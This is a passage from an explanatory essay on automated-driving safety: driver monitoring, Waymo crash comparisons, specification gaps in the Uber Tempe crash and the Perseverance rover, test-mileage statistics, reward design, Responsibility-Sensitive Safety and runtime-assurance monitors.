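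In the Volvo track tests, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at an obstacle, but not that the driver expects the car to brake for it.

Drivers can also learn to satisfy the monitor. In a study that IIHS published in 2024, 14 people used Autopilot for about 12,000 miles and received about 3,900 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within about three seconds, often with a nudge of the wheel, and over time they learned to avoid stronger warnings. The sample was small, and the cars predated the recall. IIHS has also tested the safeguards in cars from several makers, and its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* concludes that they are "not robust enough".

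Shared control has less direct evidence behind it. Comparing Autopilot with its competitors suggests that cooperative steering helps, but the cars differed in many other ways, and no crash study has isolated the effect of cooperative steering. Better driver monitoring seems worth having because attentive drivers are safer than distracted ones, but trials haven't shown that it makes people dependable supervisors of a system that almost never fails.

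### Removing the supervisor

The other reply is to build a car that doesn't need a supervisor. Waymo has done this with its robotaxis, in cities and conditions it has chosen. Waymo researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers, and the larger one, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the biggest reduction in that study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

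An independent analysis by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, comes from IIHS and has not yet passed peer review. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. During that period companies had to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each account and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it. That left 64 Waymo crashes, counting doubtful cases against the company. They compared these with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding motorways:

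| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. The overall reduction has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a reduction of about 67%, so the overall result doesn't depend on the mix of cities.

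Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be chance. This counts against the suspicion that cautious robotaxis only avoid blame for crashes by braking so sharply that other drivers hit them. The evidence on cyclists is much weaker because it rests on three crashes, and the rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than human drivers' to nearly four times as high.

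Comparing injuries takes more care, because nobody can be hurt inside an empty car, and nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had no one on board. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes across several companies involved an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Among occupied driverless cars, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap with human drivers. These percentages are shares of crashes that had already happened, so they don't contradict the lower crash rate.

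Fatal crashes are too rare for 50 million miles of driving to show whether Waymo's rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the human rate in these cities, Waymo would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of the same result. A fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive about 136 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human one.

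The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and many older cars without AEB. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly accounts for the older cars by comparing insurance claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, although Waymo helped to write the study.

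IIHS's president, David Harkey, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the result applies "on a limited scale". The result can't be assumed to hold for other companies, bad weather or faster roads. In November 2026, CBT News reported that Waymo had halted motorway rides in the United States. California had barred Waymo's cars from motorways after some drove into active construction zones.

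### Remote staff

Waymo's driverless cars still have human support. When a car can't determine how to proceed, remote staff provide information, such as whether a lane is closed, but the car still does the driving. Teoh and colleagues note that the federal crash data don't distinguish this remote assistance from teleoperation, and they want regulators to require the distinction. Without records of when staff helped, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's safety depends on that help.

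Unlike a driver who must take over at speed, a remote assistant can spend a minute understanding the scene if the car has stopped somewhere safe. This is close to Bainbridge's advice that a machine should shut itself down where stopping causes few problems. The approach works less well on a motorway, where a stopped car is itself a hazard, and it doesn't help when the car's software misreads the scene with high confidence and so doesn't request assistance.

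### A trial that could settle the question

Existing studies compare people who bought a system with people who didn't, or miles driven with it on with miles driven with it off. These groups may differ in other ways that affect crashes, a problem that a randomised trial would avoid. A carmaker could sell volunteers the same model with the same sensors, headlights and automatic emergency braking, and use software to randomly assign each car one of three versions: no partial automation, ordinary partial automation, or partial automation with strong driver monitoring and shared control. The cars would record when the system was on, and independent researchers would count all crashes in each group, whether or not the system was on.

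The trial would have to be large. Suppose cars without the system cover 5,000 motorway miles a year and have one relevant crash per million of those miles. The trial would need about 70,000 cars in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in crashes. If drivers used a system with that effect for only half of their motorway miles, the reduction would shrink to 10% and each group would need about 300,000 cars. Large carmakers sell enough cars to do this, but they would have to let outsiders publish the result.

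Driverless cars need a different study, because their passengers aren't supervisors. Researchers would compare them with human drivers in modern cars on the same streets at the same times, using mileage that someone other than the operator had verified. They would also need a log of every request for remote help, with the advice given and what the car would have done without it.

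## Why a complete specification is hard to write

Even an inattentive driver supervising a machine can sometimes handle a situation that its designers overlooked. When nobody is supervising, the designers have to decide beforehand what the machine should do in every situation it might meet. They can do this for a thermostat, but nobody has done it for a car in city traffic.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

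*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives a widely used account of the problem. A requirement, R, states what should be true in the world, such as "no collision". A specification, S, deals only with the machine's inputs and outputs, because the machine has access to only a small part of the world. A car's computer receives radar echoes and camera images and sends commands to the brakes, so S has to be about echoes, images and commands.

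Designers connect the two with assumptions about the world, K, which should hold whatever the machine does. (The 1995 paper calls them E, for environment.) The specification is good enough if

K and S together imply R.

Jackson and Zave's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement, R, is that entries never exceed payments. The turnstile's computer can't detect entries, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The domain knowledge, K, supplies the missing facts: nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, nobody can push a locked barrier, and at least 760 milliseconds pass between pushes. The specification, S, can then require the computer to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the push that uses up the last payment.

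If a visitor jumps over the barrier, K is false and the zoo loses money. The computer has still done everything in S, so an engineer who tested it against S would find no fault.

The second requirement, that anyone who has paid can enter, was harder to write. No machine could guarantee this, because a queue or a police cordon might keep a visitor out. Jackson and Zave had to weaken the requirement to state only that the machine itself would not prevent entry.

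Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a car whose software releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. But starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the car could release its handbrake when the driver did not intend to move, even though the software was working exactly as specified.

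False assumptions have also contributed to fatal accidents. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. Spoilers and reverse thrust help an aircraft stop but are dangerous in the air, so the A320's computer blocked them until it registered a landing. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the crew approached faster than usual because of a wind warning, and touched down so lightly that the left landing gear did not compress enough for the computer to register the landing. The spoilers and reverse thrust came on about nine seconds late, enough time for an aircraft at 70 m/s to travel 630 m. Van Lamsweerde gives another possible cause, an assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway. On a wet runway, the tyres can slide over the water without turning.

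### Keeping a two-second gap

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) seems easy to specify. Suppose R is "stay about two seconds behind the vehicle ahead". S might be "if the nearest moving object in the radar beam is less than two seconds away, slow down, by up to 3 m/s²". The control law given earlier would fill in the details. K includes the assumptions that the nearest moving object in the beam is the vehicle ahead, that every vehicle reflects enough radar, and that the brakes work as expected. On a straight, dry motorway with one car ahead, K is true and S is enough. Ordinary traffic soon causes trouble:

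| What happens | What fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in one second ahead | R | The gap is too short before the machine can do anything |
| The traffic ahead is stationary | S | S covers only moving objects |
| The road bends | K | The nearest object in the beam may be in the next lane |
| The vehicle ahead is a motorcycle | K | It may reflect too little radar or ride at the edge of the beam |
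| Heavy rain falls | K and R | The brakes slow the car less than expected, and two seconds may not be enough |

After a cut-in, the car can only restore the gap, so R has to specify how quickly. At 30 m/s, a car that is 30 m behind and slows by 2 m/s needs 15 seconds to open the gap to 60 m. Braking harder restores the gap sooner but puts the driver behind at risk.

Many adaptive cruise control systems have ignored stationary objects because radar also reflects off signs, bridges and parked cars. If designers make the car respond to stationary objects, it has to tell a stopped lorry from a sign, and it will sometimes brake when the road is clear.

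On a bend with a radius of 500 m, the lane 60 m ahead is shifted sideways by 60² ÷ (2 × 500) = 3.6 m, about the width of a lane. The car can estimate the curvature from its own steering and look for vehicles along the curve. This assumes that the road ahead bends as much as the road under the car, which is false at the start and end of every bend.

R itself can be wrong, for example in rain. Suppose the car ahead can brake at 6 m/s² on the wet road, but the follower has worn tyres and manages only 3.5 m/s². From 30 m/s, the car ahead stops in 75 m and the follower in 129 m. Even with a control delay of 0.3 seconds, the follower needs a gap of about 63 m, but a two-second gap is 60 m. The follower would meet R until the car ahead braked, and would then hit that car.

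Each repair makes S longer and usually adds another assumption to K.

### Why the exceptions keep coming

One difficulty is the number of possible combinations of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether the road is wet and whether a cyclist is nearby, can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. At a minute each, testing them all would take about two years, and a twenty-first condition would double the time. If engineers assume that no failure requires more than two conditions at once, eight well-chosen tests are enough to include every combination of any two. But that assumption is also part of K, and some accidents happen only when three or four conditions coincide.

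The twenty conditions form a finite list, but John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued around 1980 that lists of conditions for real tasks have no natural end. To cross a river in a rowing boat, you need oars that are unbroken and fit the boat, and a boat that doesn't leak. A reader can always think of another condition, however many the writer lists. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

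He proposed solving this by having a program assume that everything is normal unless it has evidence otherwise. People do something similar, and it works for most purposes. But a safety-critical system may have no sensor that could provide that evidence, just as the zoo's turnstile cannot detect somebody in mid-air.

Some concepts in a requirement also have no formal definition. "Stop for pedestrians" is clear to a person, but a programmer would have to specify which patterns of pixels and laser echoes count as a pedestrian. The definition should include someone in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter and a worker climbing out of a manhole, but exclude a shop dummy and a person on a poster. By contrast, engineers can define "too steep" for a rover in degrees.

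Other road users also respond to the machine. In 2018 the transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball modelled an encounter between a pedestrian and a car as a game of chicken. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always give way, they have less reason to wait for a gap in the traffic. A designer who studied how people cross in front of human drivers would then have the wrong K, even if the study was accurate. This is a model's prediction, but it shows how releasing a product could change the facts its specification depends on. Sifakis adds that the number of vehicles around a driverless car changes unpredictably and that their goals may conflict, whereas a chess program always faces one opponent under fixed rules.

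The world can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Shared electric scooters spread through many cities within a few years from 2017, adding road users who move faster than pedestrians and often ride on pavements. Because of such changes, *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops of researchers and officials, concludes that nobody can establish the safety of an autonomous system once and for all. A safety argument holds only under the conditions it assumes, and must be revised when those conditions change.

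Finally, requirements conflict. A car should obey road markings and reach its destination. If a van has broken down on a road with a solid centre line, the car must either cross the line or wait behind the van indefinitely. Ranking the rules above progress leaves the car stuck, so designers need an exception that specifies how long to wait and how clear the other lane must be. Drivers settle such conflicts with a rough sense of what each rule is for, which is difficult to write into S.

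### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the semantic gap as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification covers. It gives three causes: the complexity and unpredictability of the surroundings, the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine.

The third cause is the removal of the human operator, which is easy to overlook because the surroundings may stay the same. A city street is no more complicated for a driverless car than for a car with ordinary cruise control. But the designers of ordinary cruise control can specify "hold this speed until the driver brakes" and leave every difficult case to the driver. The specification for a driverless car has to cover those cases too, including situations in which no action is completely safe.

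*Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) states that current safety engineering covers only predictable systems in well-defined conditions, and usually relies on a person as the final backup, as today's autopilots do.

The car industry's main standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, has a related limit, because it deals with hazards that malfunctions cause. It applies when a camera fails, but not when every part works and the car misjudges the scene. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Burton and colleagues found in 2019 that work on this approach still concentrated on driver assistance. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) still treat these risks as a major source of uncertainty in showing that automated driving is safe.

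Burton and colleagues acknowledge that the semantic gap is a problem for any complex system, and that engineers have long used reviews and field trials to check whether a specification matches what people want. They argue that these methods work much less well when the surroundings are unpredictable and the machine makes more of the decisions.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A human operator was in the driving seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

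The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. The investigators found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software predicted an object's path partly from its past movement, but whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, yet the software kept reclassifying her, and it often predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the lane she was in.

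The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that the car was about to hit a bicycle, but it then held back its response for a second. Uber had added this delay because the software raised false alarms, and braking hard for each one would also have been dangerous. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid the crash. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as possible just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator had been looking at a television programme on her phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

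At 44 mph (19.7 m/s), a car with a control delay of 0.3 seconds that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 34 m to stop. The Volvo was that far away 1.7 seconds before the impact, so it could have stopped if the software had identified the danger at any time in the first 3.9 seconds after detecting her. Uber also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, K contained at least two false assumptions: that people cross at crosswalks, and that the operator was watching the road. The rule that discarded old positions was a fault in S. Software that did everything its designers had specified would still not have met the requirement to avoid hitting people.

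The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The crash shows that designers can leave out an obvious case, and that a human operator who is supposed to make up for the omission may not do so. It doesn't show that a complete specification is impossible, because people cross roads away from crosswalks every day and the designers could have included that case.

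### Unexpected ground on Mars

The operators of the Perseverance rover had less chance of knowing what to expect. Maimone and colleagues describe its climb out of Jezero Crater in late 2024, when two assumptions about the ground proved wrong within a few months.

The first concerned Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. The route planners expected an easy climb, because the slope was only moderately steep and looked like loose ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the wheels got very little grip. Several drives stopped early because the rover slipped too much, even after the team raised the slip limits. Planners noticed rocks showing through on the northern side and guessed that the ground there might be firmer. They got the rover there by driving it sideways along the slope, backwards, and sometimes both at once.

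At a nearby site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees. At 94% slip, the wheels turn far enough to cover nearly 17 m for every metre the rover advances. The scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock they wanted to study there.

The second assumption was that the ground always has enough visible detail for visual odometry. Near the top of the climb, the rover crossed 75 m of ground so bland that the software often found no features to track. Visual odometry failed 34 times over three drives, 42% of all such failures in the mission up to sol 1710, in December 2025. On the second of these drives it failed 21 times in 50 m. If it ran about once a metre, that is a failure rate of around 40%, compared with 0.17% over the whole mission. The failures clustered because they had a common cause, so the mission average could not be used to predict the failure rate on this ground.

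On the first two drives, the rover stopped, as its specification required. For the third, planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. They considered this safe because the ground had proved firm and the rover's mechanical design allows it to free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 m without moving it forward. The measurement failures continued for 26 m, until the rover reached ground with more visible detail.

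People therefore repaired the specification using knowledge that the software didn't have. They could take days to do this because the rover was safe while stationary, whereas in Tempe only 5.6 seconds were available.

The team has also revised limits that were too strict. When Perseverance landed, its self-driving software would not plan a path that tilted the rover by more than 16 degrees. Engineers had based this limit on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand dunes. The limit suited the crater floor for three years, but steeper or rockier ground then prevented any autonomous driving for about two months between March and May 2024. Engineers ran many randomised simulations to check that a higher limit would not worsen the software's overall performance. The new limits were part of a wider set of changes, including 14 to the driving and position-finding software that the rover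 began using in August 2025.

Even a well-chosen limit on tilt can be too strict on rock and too lenient on loose ground, because safety depends on grip, which nobody can measure from a picture.

### What test driving can prove

Designers who can't list every situation might hope to find the ones they missed through enough driving. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving it would take to show that a driverless car kills no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

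If a car's true rate is r deaths per mile and each mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of driving n miles with no deaths is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than r, testers need a run so long that a car at that rate would complete it without a death only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

n = ln(20) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

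A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. If one person died during that driving, supporting the same claim would take about 435 million miles. The earlier figure of 136 million miles for Waymo was lower mainly because the human benchmark in its cities was about twice as high.

Estimating the death rate is harder than setting an upper limit on it. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, testers need to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

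Software updates make the problem worse, because the miles driven before an update were driven by different software. Suppose a fleet drives 150 million miles a year and gets new software every two months, so that each version covers 25 million miles. Even if nobody died in those miles, they would show only that the death rate is below 12 per 100 million miles, or 11 times the human rate. If an update introduced a fault that killed someone every 50 million miles on average, there would be a 61% chance that nobody died of it before the next version arrived.

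Engineers can reuse some of the old evidence if they can show that an update affects only part of the system, but small changes can have unexpected effects. On Perseverance, operators changed some motor settings to prevent one kind of sudden braking. The rover's steering motors then began to report faults on easy ground, because the change had also shortened the time the software spent monitoring the motors' movement.

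Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so testers can learn about them from far fewer miles. About 50 million miles were enough for the IIHS comparison of Waymo with human drivers, but testers would learn little about driving in snow from more miles in Phoenix.

Simulation is cheaper and can include dangerous situations, but only those that somebody has thought of or that a program can generate from somebody's description. If engineers assume that pedestrians use crosswalks, they may well build the same assumption into their simulator. Physical tests have the same weakness. JPL tested Perseverance's wheel motors for 40 km, twice the distance it expected the rover to travel. When JPL later tested them for a longer mission, it discovered that the rover had been using its brakes on Mars much more than engineers had modelled.

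### Learning from examples

Machine learning lets engineers build a system that recognises pedestrians without defining "pedestrian". They collect many pictures, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and adjust a neural network until its answers match. This works far better than any written definition has, but Burton and colleagues argue that the difficulty moves to showing that what the network learned is what the engineers meant. For example, a network might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame, but 26% in the next, with "road sign" at 67%, even though a person would see no difference between the frames.

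The training examples become a kind of specification, with the same kinds of omissions as a written one. If no training picture shows someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night, the network can only classify such a person by extrapolating from other pictures. Someone also has to tell the people labelling the pictures whether that person counts as a pedestrian, a cyclist or both.

A network can also match its examples for the wrong reason. In 2019 Pim de Haan and colleagues described a network that learns to drive by copying people, using pictures that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the human drivers almost perfectly by braking when the light is on. But on the road it would never start to brake, because the light stays off until the car is braking.

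Copying people also provides few examples of emergencies, because good drivers seldom get into them. In 2022 Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained driving software on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities, then added reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions in simulation and learns to choose those that earn a higher score, or reward. Simple rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road reduced failures in the hardest simulated situations by more than 38% compared with copying alone.

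A designer who uses rewards has to put a number on everything that matters. Suppose the designer gives a car one point for each metre of progress and takes away 10,000 points for each crash. A car that crashed every 20 km would gain 20,000 points between crashes and lose 10,000 at each one, so it would score better than a parked car. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a police-reported crash about every 396,000 km. The penalty would have to be about 400 million points to make parking score better than driving for any car that crashed more often than that. But with such a large penalty, a program that crashes often during training may learn never to move.

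In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Bradley Knox and colleagues devised eight simple tests for reward functions, the formulas that calculate the score, and found flaws in nearly all the published ones they examined. Of the functions for which they could compare driving with staying parked, even the most cautious favoured driving for a car that crashed far more often than they estimated drunk teenagers do.

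Most of these reward functions were for experiments in simulators, and no company had used them to control cars on public roads. But they appeared in leading journals and conferences, so they are still good evidence that experts find rewards hard to write. A 2024 review by Ahmed Abouelazm and colleagues found that researchers still usually added up separate scores for safety, comfort, progress and obeying traffic rules, with little regard for the situation. A weight for comfort that suits an empty motorway makes no sense when a child runs into the road.

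Learning therefore helps most with concepts that people can recognise but can't define. It helps less with rare situations and conflicting requirements, because people still have to supply examples of the situations or decide how much weight each requirement gets.

### The link between autonomy and foresight

As defined earlier, a task needs autonomy only if no simpler machine, such as one that follows fixed rules, would do. Fixed rules are enough when designers can foresee the conditions well, as they could for the X-29's flight controls. The tasks left for autonomy are therefore mostly those in which designers know least about what the machine will meet. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) makes a similar point about moving tasks from people to machines. A conventional controller works within limits that engineers set on a few physical quantities, while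 people interpret everything else. When the machine takes over the interpreting, designers can no longer put firm bounds on its surroundings or its goals.

Perseverance needs to choose its own path because nobody has seen the ground close up, which is also why nobody could warn it about Summerland Trail. A drone in a dogfight needs to choose its own manoeuvres because its opponent is trying to surprise it. More research can reduce the errors in K in both cases, but if it removed them all, the designers could write the route or the manoeuvres in advance and would have much less need for autonomy.

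Designers can know a good deal about what a machine must never do even when they know little about what it will encounter. Engineers could say how far the Perseverance rover may tilt before it has to stop, though nobody could have drawn its path in advance.

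## The view that a limited specification is enough

Some engineers think a driverless car doesn't need a complete specification, which they accept nobody can write. They would have designers specify only what the car must never do, the conditions in which it may run, and what it does when those conditions end. Within these limits, a complex program can choose any action, even if nobody can fully explain its choices.

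In Jackson and Zave's terms, this makes the requirement R weaker and the assumptions K easier to satisfy. "Never hit the vehicle ahead" is a much weaker requirement than "drive well", and designers who doubt that their car can handle snow can keep it off snowy roads. The specification S then only has to ensure that the weaker requirement is met in conditions the designers have partly chosen.

Rules about what a machine must never do can't make it useful, since even a parked car satisfies them all. Supporters of a limited specification leave progress and comfort to the complex program and accept that it will sometimes get them wrong. For example, a car might wait too long behind a broken-down van, which is a nuisance but doesn't hurt anyone.

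### Where the system may run

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as road, weather, speed or terrain, in which a system is meant to work. The designers of a robotaxi might limit it to mapped streets in one city, at up to 45 mph, without snow or thick fog, so that they need no rules for driving in snow. But an ODD limits the conditions more than it limits what other people do in them. Uber's test car in Tempe was on an ordinary city road that the company had chosen, but its software didn't allow for someone walking across the road there.

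The machine also has to notice when it is leaving its domain. It can compare its position with a map, and a sensor can detect rain, but black ice may look like a wet road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that events can force a car out of its domain, and proposes defensive rules that would usually bring the car to a stop in such cases.

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on hazards that arise without a fault, deals with what designers don't yet know. Koopman and colleagues describe a draft of the standard that divides driving situations into four groups: known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. If test drivers discover that a low sun blinds the car's camera, that situation moves from unknown unsafe to known unsafe. Engineers can then add a radar that works in glare, or remove driving towards a low sun from the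 ODD.

The aim is to shrink both unsafe groups and to find as many new unsafe situations as possible for a given amount of effort. Nobody can count the situations still in the unknown group, so a team that stops finding new ones may have found nearly all of them or may be looking in the wrong places.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to write down what a car must never do is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS puts into mathematical form five rules that a driving instructor might give: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

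For two cars in one lane, the car behind must keep at least the distance

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B).

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the longest time the car behind takes to start braking. During that time it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead may brake at up to B. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

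Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 = 79 m, or 2.6 seconds of driving. If the gap falls below this, the car behind must start braking within half a second and continue until the gap is safe again.

The proof that this prevents a collision covers the worst case the assumptions allow, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the rule replaces a question about the future with an inequality the car can check now. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the result for movement along the lane.

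The proof doesn't supply the numbers, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| The car behind takes 1.5 s to respond | 127 m | 4.2 s |
| The car behind can brake at 7 m/s² | 28 m | 0.9 s |
| The car behind is on snow and manages only 2 m/s² | 199 m | 6.6 s |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m | 3.0 s |
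| The car ahead could stop instantly | 135 m | 4.5 s |

The original proof also assumed that the car ahead can brake harder than the car behind. Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can fail when this is false. Suppose the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at only 4. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the car behind needs much less room to stop. But the car behind may speed up during its half-second response time while the car ahead slows. It will then hit the car ahead unless it starts at least 1.9 m back. Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula by checking the distance throughout the braking as well as at the end.

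### Objections to RSS

One objection is that the rule would slow traffic. If cars are 5 m long and keep a gap of 79 m at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,290 cars an hour, compared with 2,160 at a gap of 1.5 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. The gap could also be shorter if the driverless car braked harder in an emergency, as in the table's third row, but the driver behind might then not manage to stop.

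No single set of values suits all weather. Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum following distance at 25 m/s for different levels of grip. It was about 40 m when both cars could brake well, but 695 m when the car behind was on ice and the car ahead was on a good surface. They propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small domains, each with its own limits on grip, slope and other conditions, and proving the rule separately in each. A car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather would switch to the domain for icy roads before it had detected any ice.

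This allows shorter gaps in good conditions, but the proof then holds only if the car has selected the right domain. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the work and employed one of its authors.

RSS also needs accurate measurements. If the car ahead is travelling at 28 m/s and the sensors report 30, the calculated distance in the example is about 7 m too short. Designers can add a margin for errors of that size, but a margin doesn't help if the sensors miss the car. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that only some perception errors matter. Failing to see an object 50 m from the side of the road, for example, doesn't change what the car has to do. This argument narrows the set of dangerous errors but doesn't address those that remain, such as failing to see a pedestrian in the lane.

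Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on independent sensing systems to guard against missed dangers. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss a danger once in 32,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But if 1% of the camera's failures have a cause that also makes the radar fail, both will fail about once in 3.2 million hours, over 300 times as often. Perseverance's visual odometry failures, which clustered on bland ground, show why engineers can't assume that failures are independent.

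Hidden road users are another difficulty. Under RSS, a car leaving a side road beside a tall building must move slowly enough to be safe from any hidden car travelling at a reasonable speed, but it may assume that nobody is coming at twice the limit. A car on a motorway may also assume that the vehicle ahead has left itself room to stop. If that vehicle instead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, the car behind may crash even though it has obeyed every rule.

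RSS therefore guarantees that a car won't cause a crash, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it won't be in one. If a pedestrian steps into the road against a red light, too late for the car to stop, the car hits the pedestrian but isn't responsible under the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a stronger guarantee is impossible, because a car surrounded by traffic can't escape if the others drive into it. They also prove that there would be no crashes if every road user followed the rules, though not everyone does.

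The industry has adopted part of the idea. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model should include, but it doesn't prescribe values such as the hardest braking to expect.

### A monitor and a backup

A proof that a following distance is safe is of little use if the software driving the car doesn't keep that distance, and the software may be too complex to verify. Runtime assurance removes the need to verify the driving software by having a simple, verified monitor override it when the car reaches a stated limit.

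The original version is the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system is running. It has a complex controller that performs well, a backup controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor that switches control between them.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The car travels 4 m during the delay and 33.3 m while braking, so the backup needs 37.3 m. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can cover another 2 m before the next check, so the monitor must switch once the obstacle is closer than 39.3 m. If the complex controller might accelerate between checks, the monitor has to switch slightly earlier.

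Hasuo points out that RSS fits this design well. The monitor switches to the backup, braking, when the gap falls below the minimum distance, and returns control to the complex controller when the gap is safe again. The rules don't have to cover every situation, because the complex controller still drives the car as well as it can in the rest. Engineers can add rules over time, but the car has no guarantee in situations the rules don't yet cover.

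If the machine starts in a safe condition, the measurements and the model of its motion are accurate enough, and the monitor and backup work, runtime assurance guarantees that the machine will stay within its limits whatever the complex controller does. The controller can even be a neural network that nobody understands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore treats runtime assurance as a practical complement to testing and verification, neither of which can guarantee that a system will encounter only what its designers anticipated.

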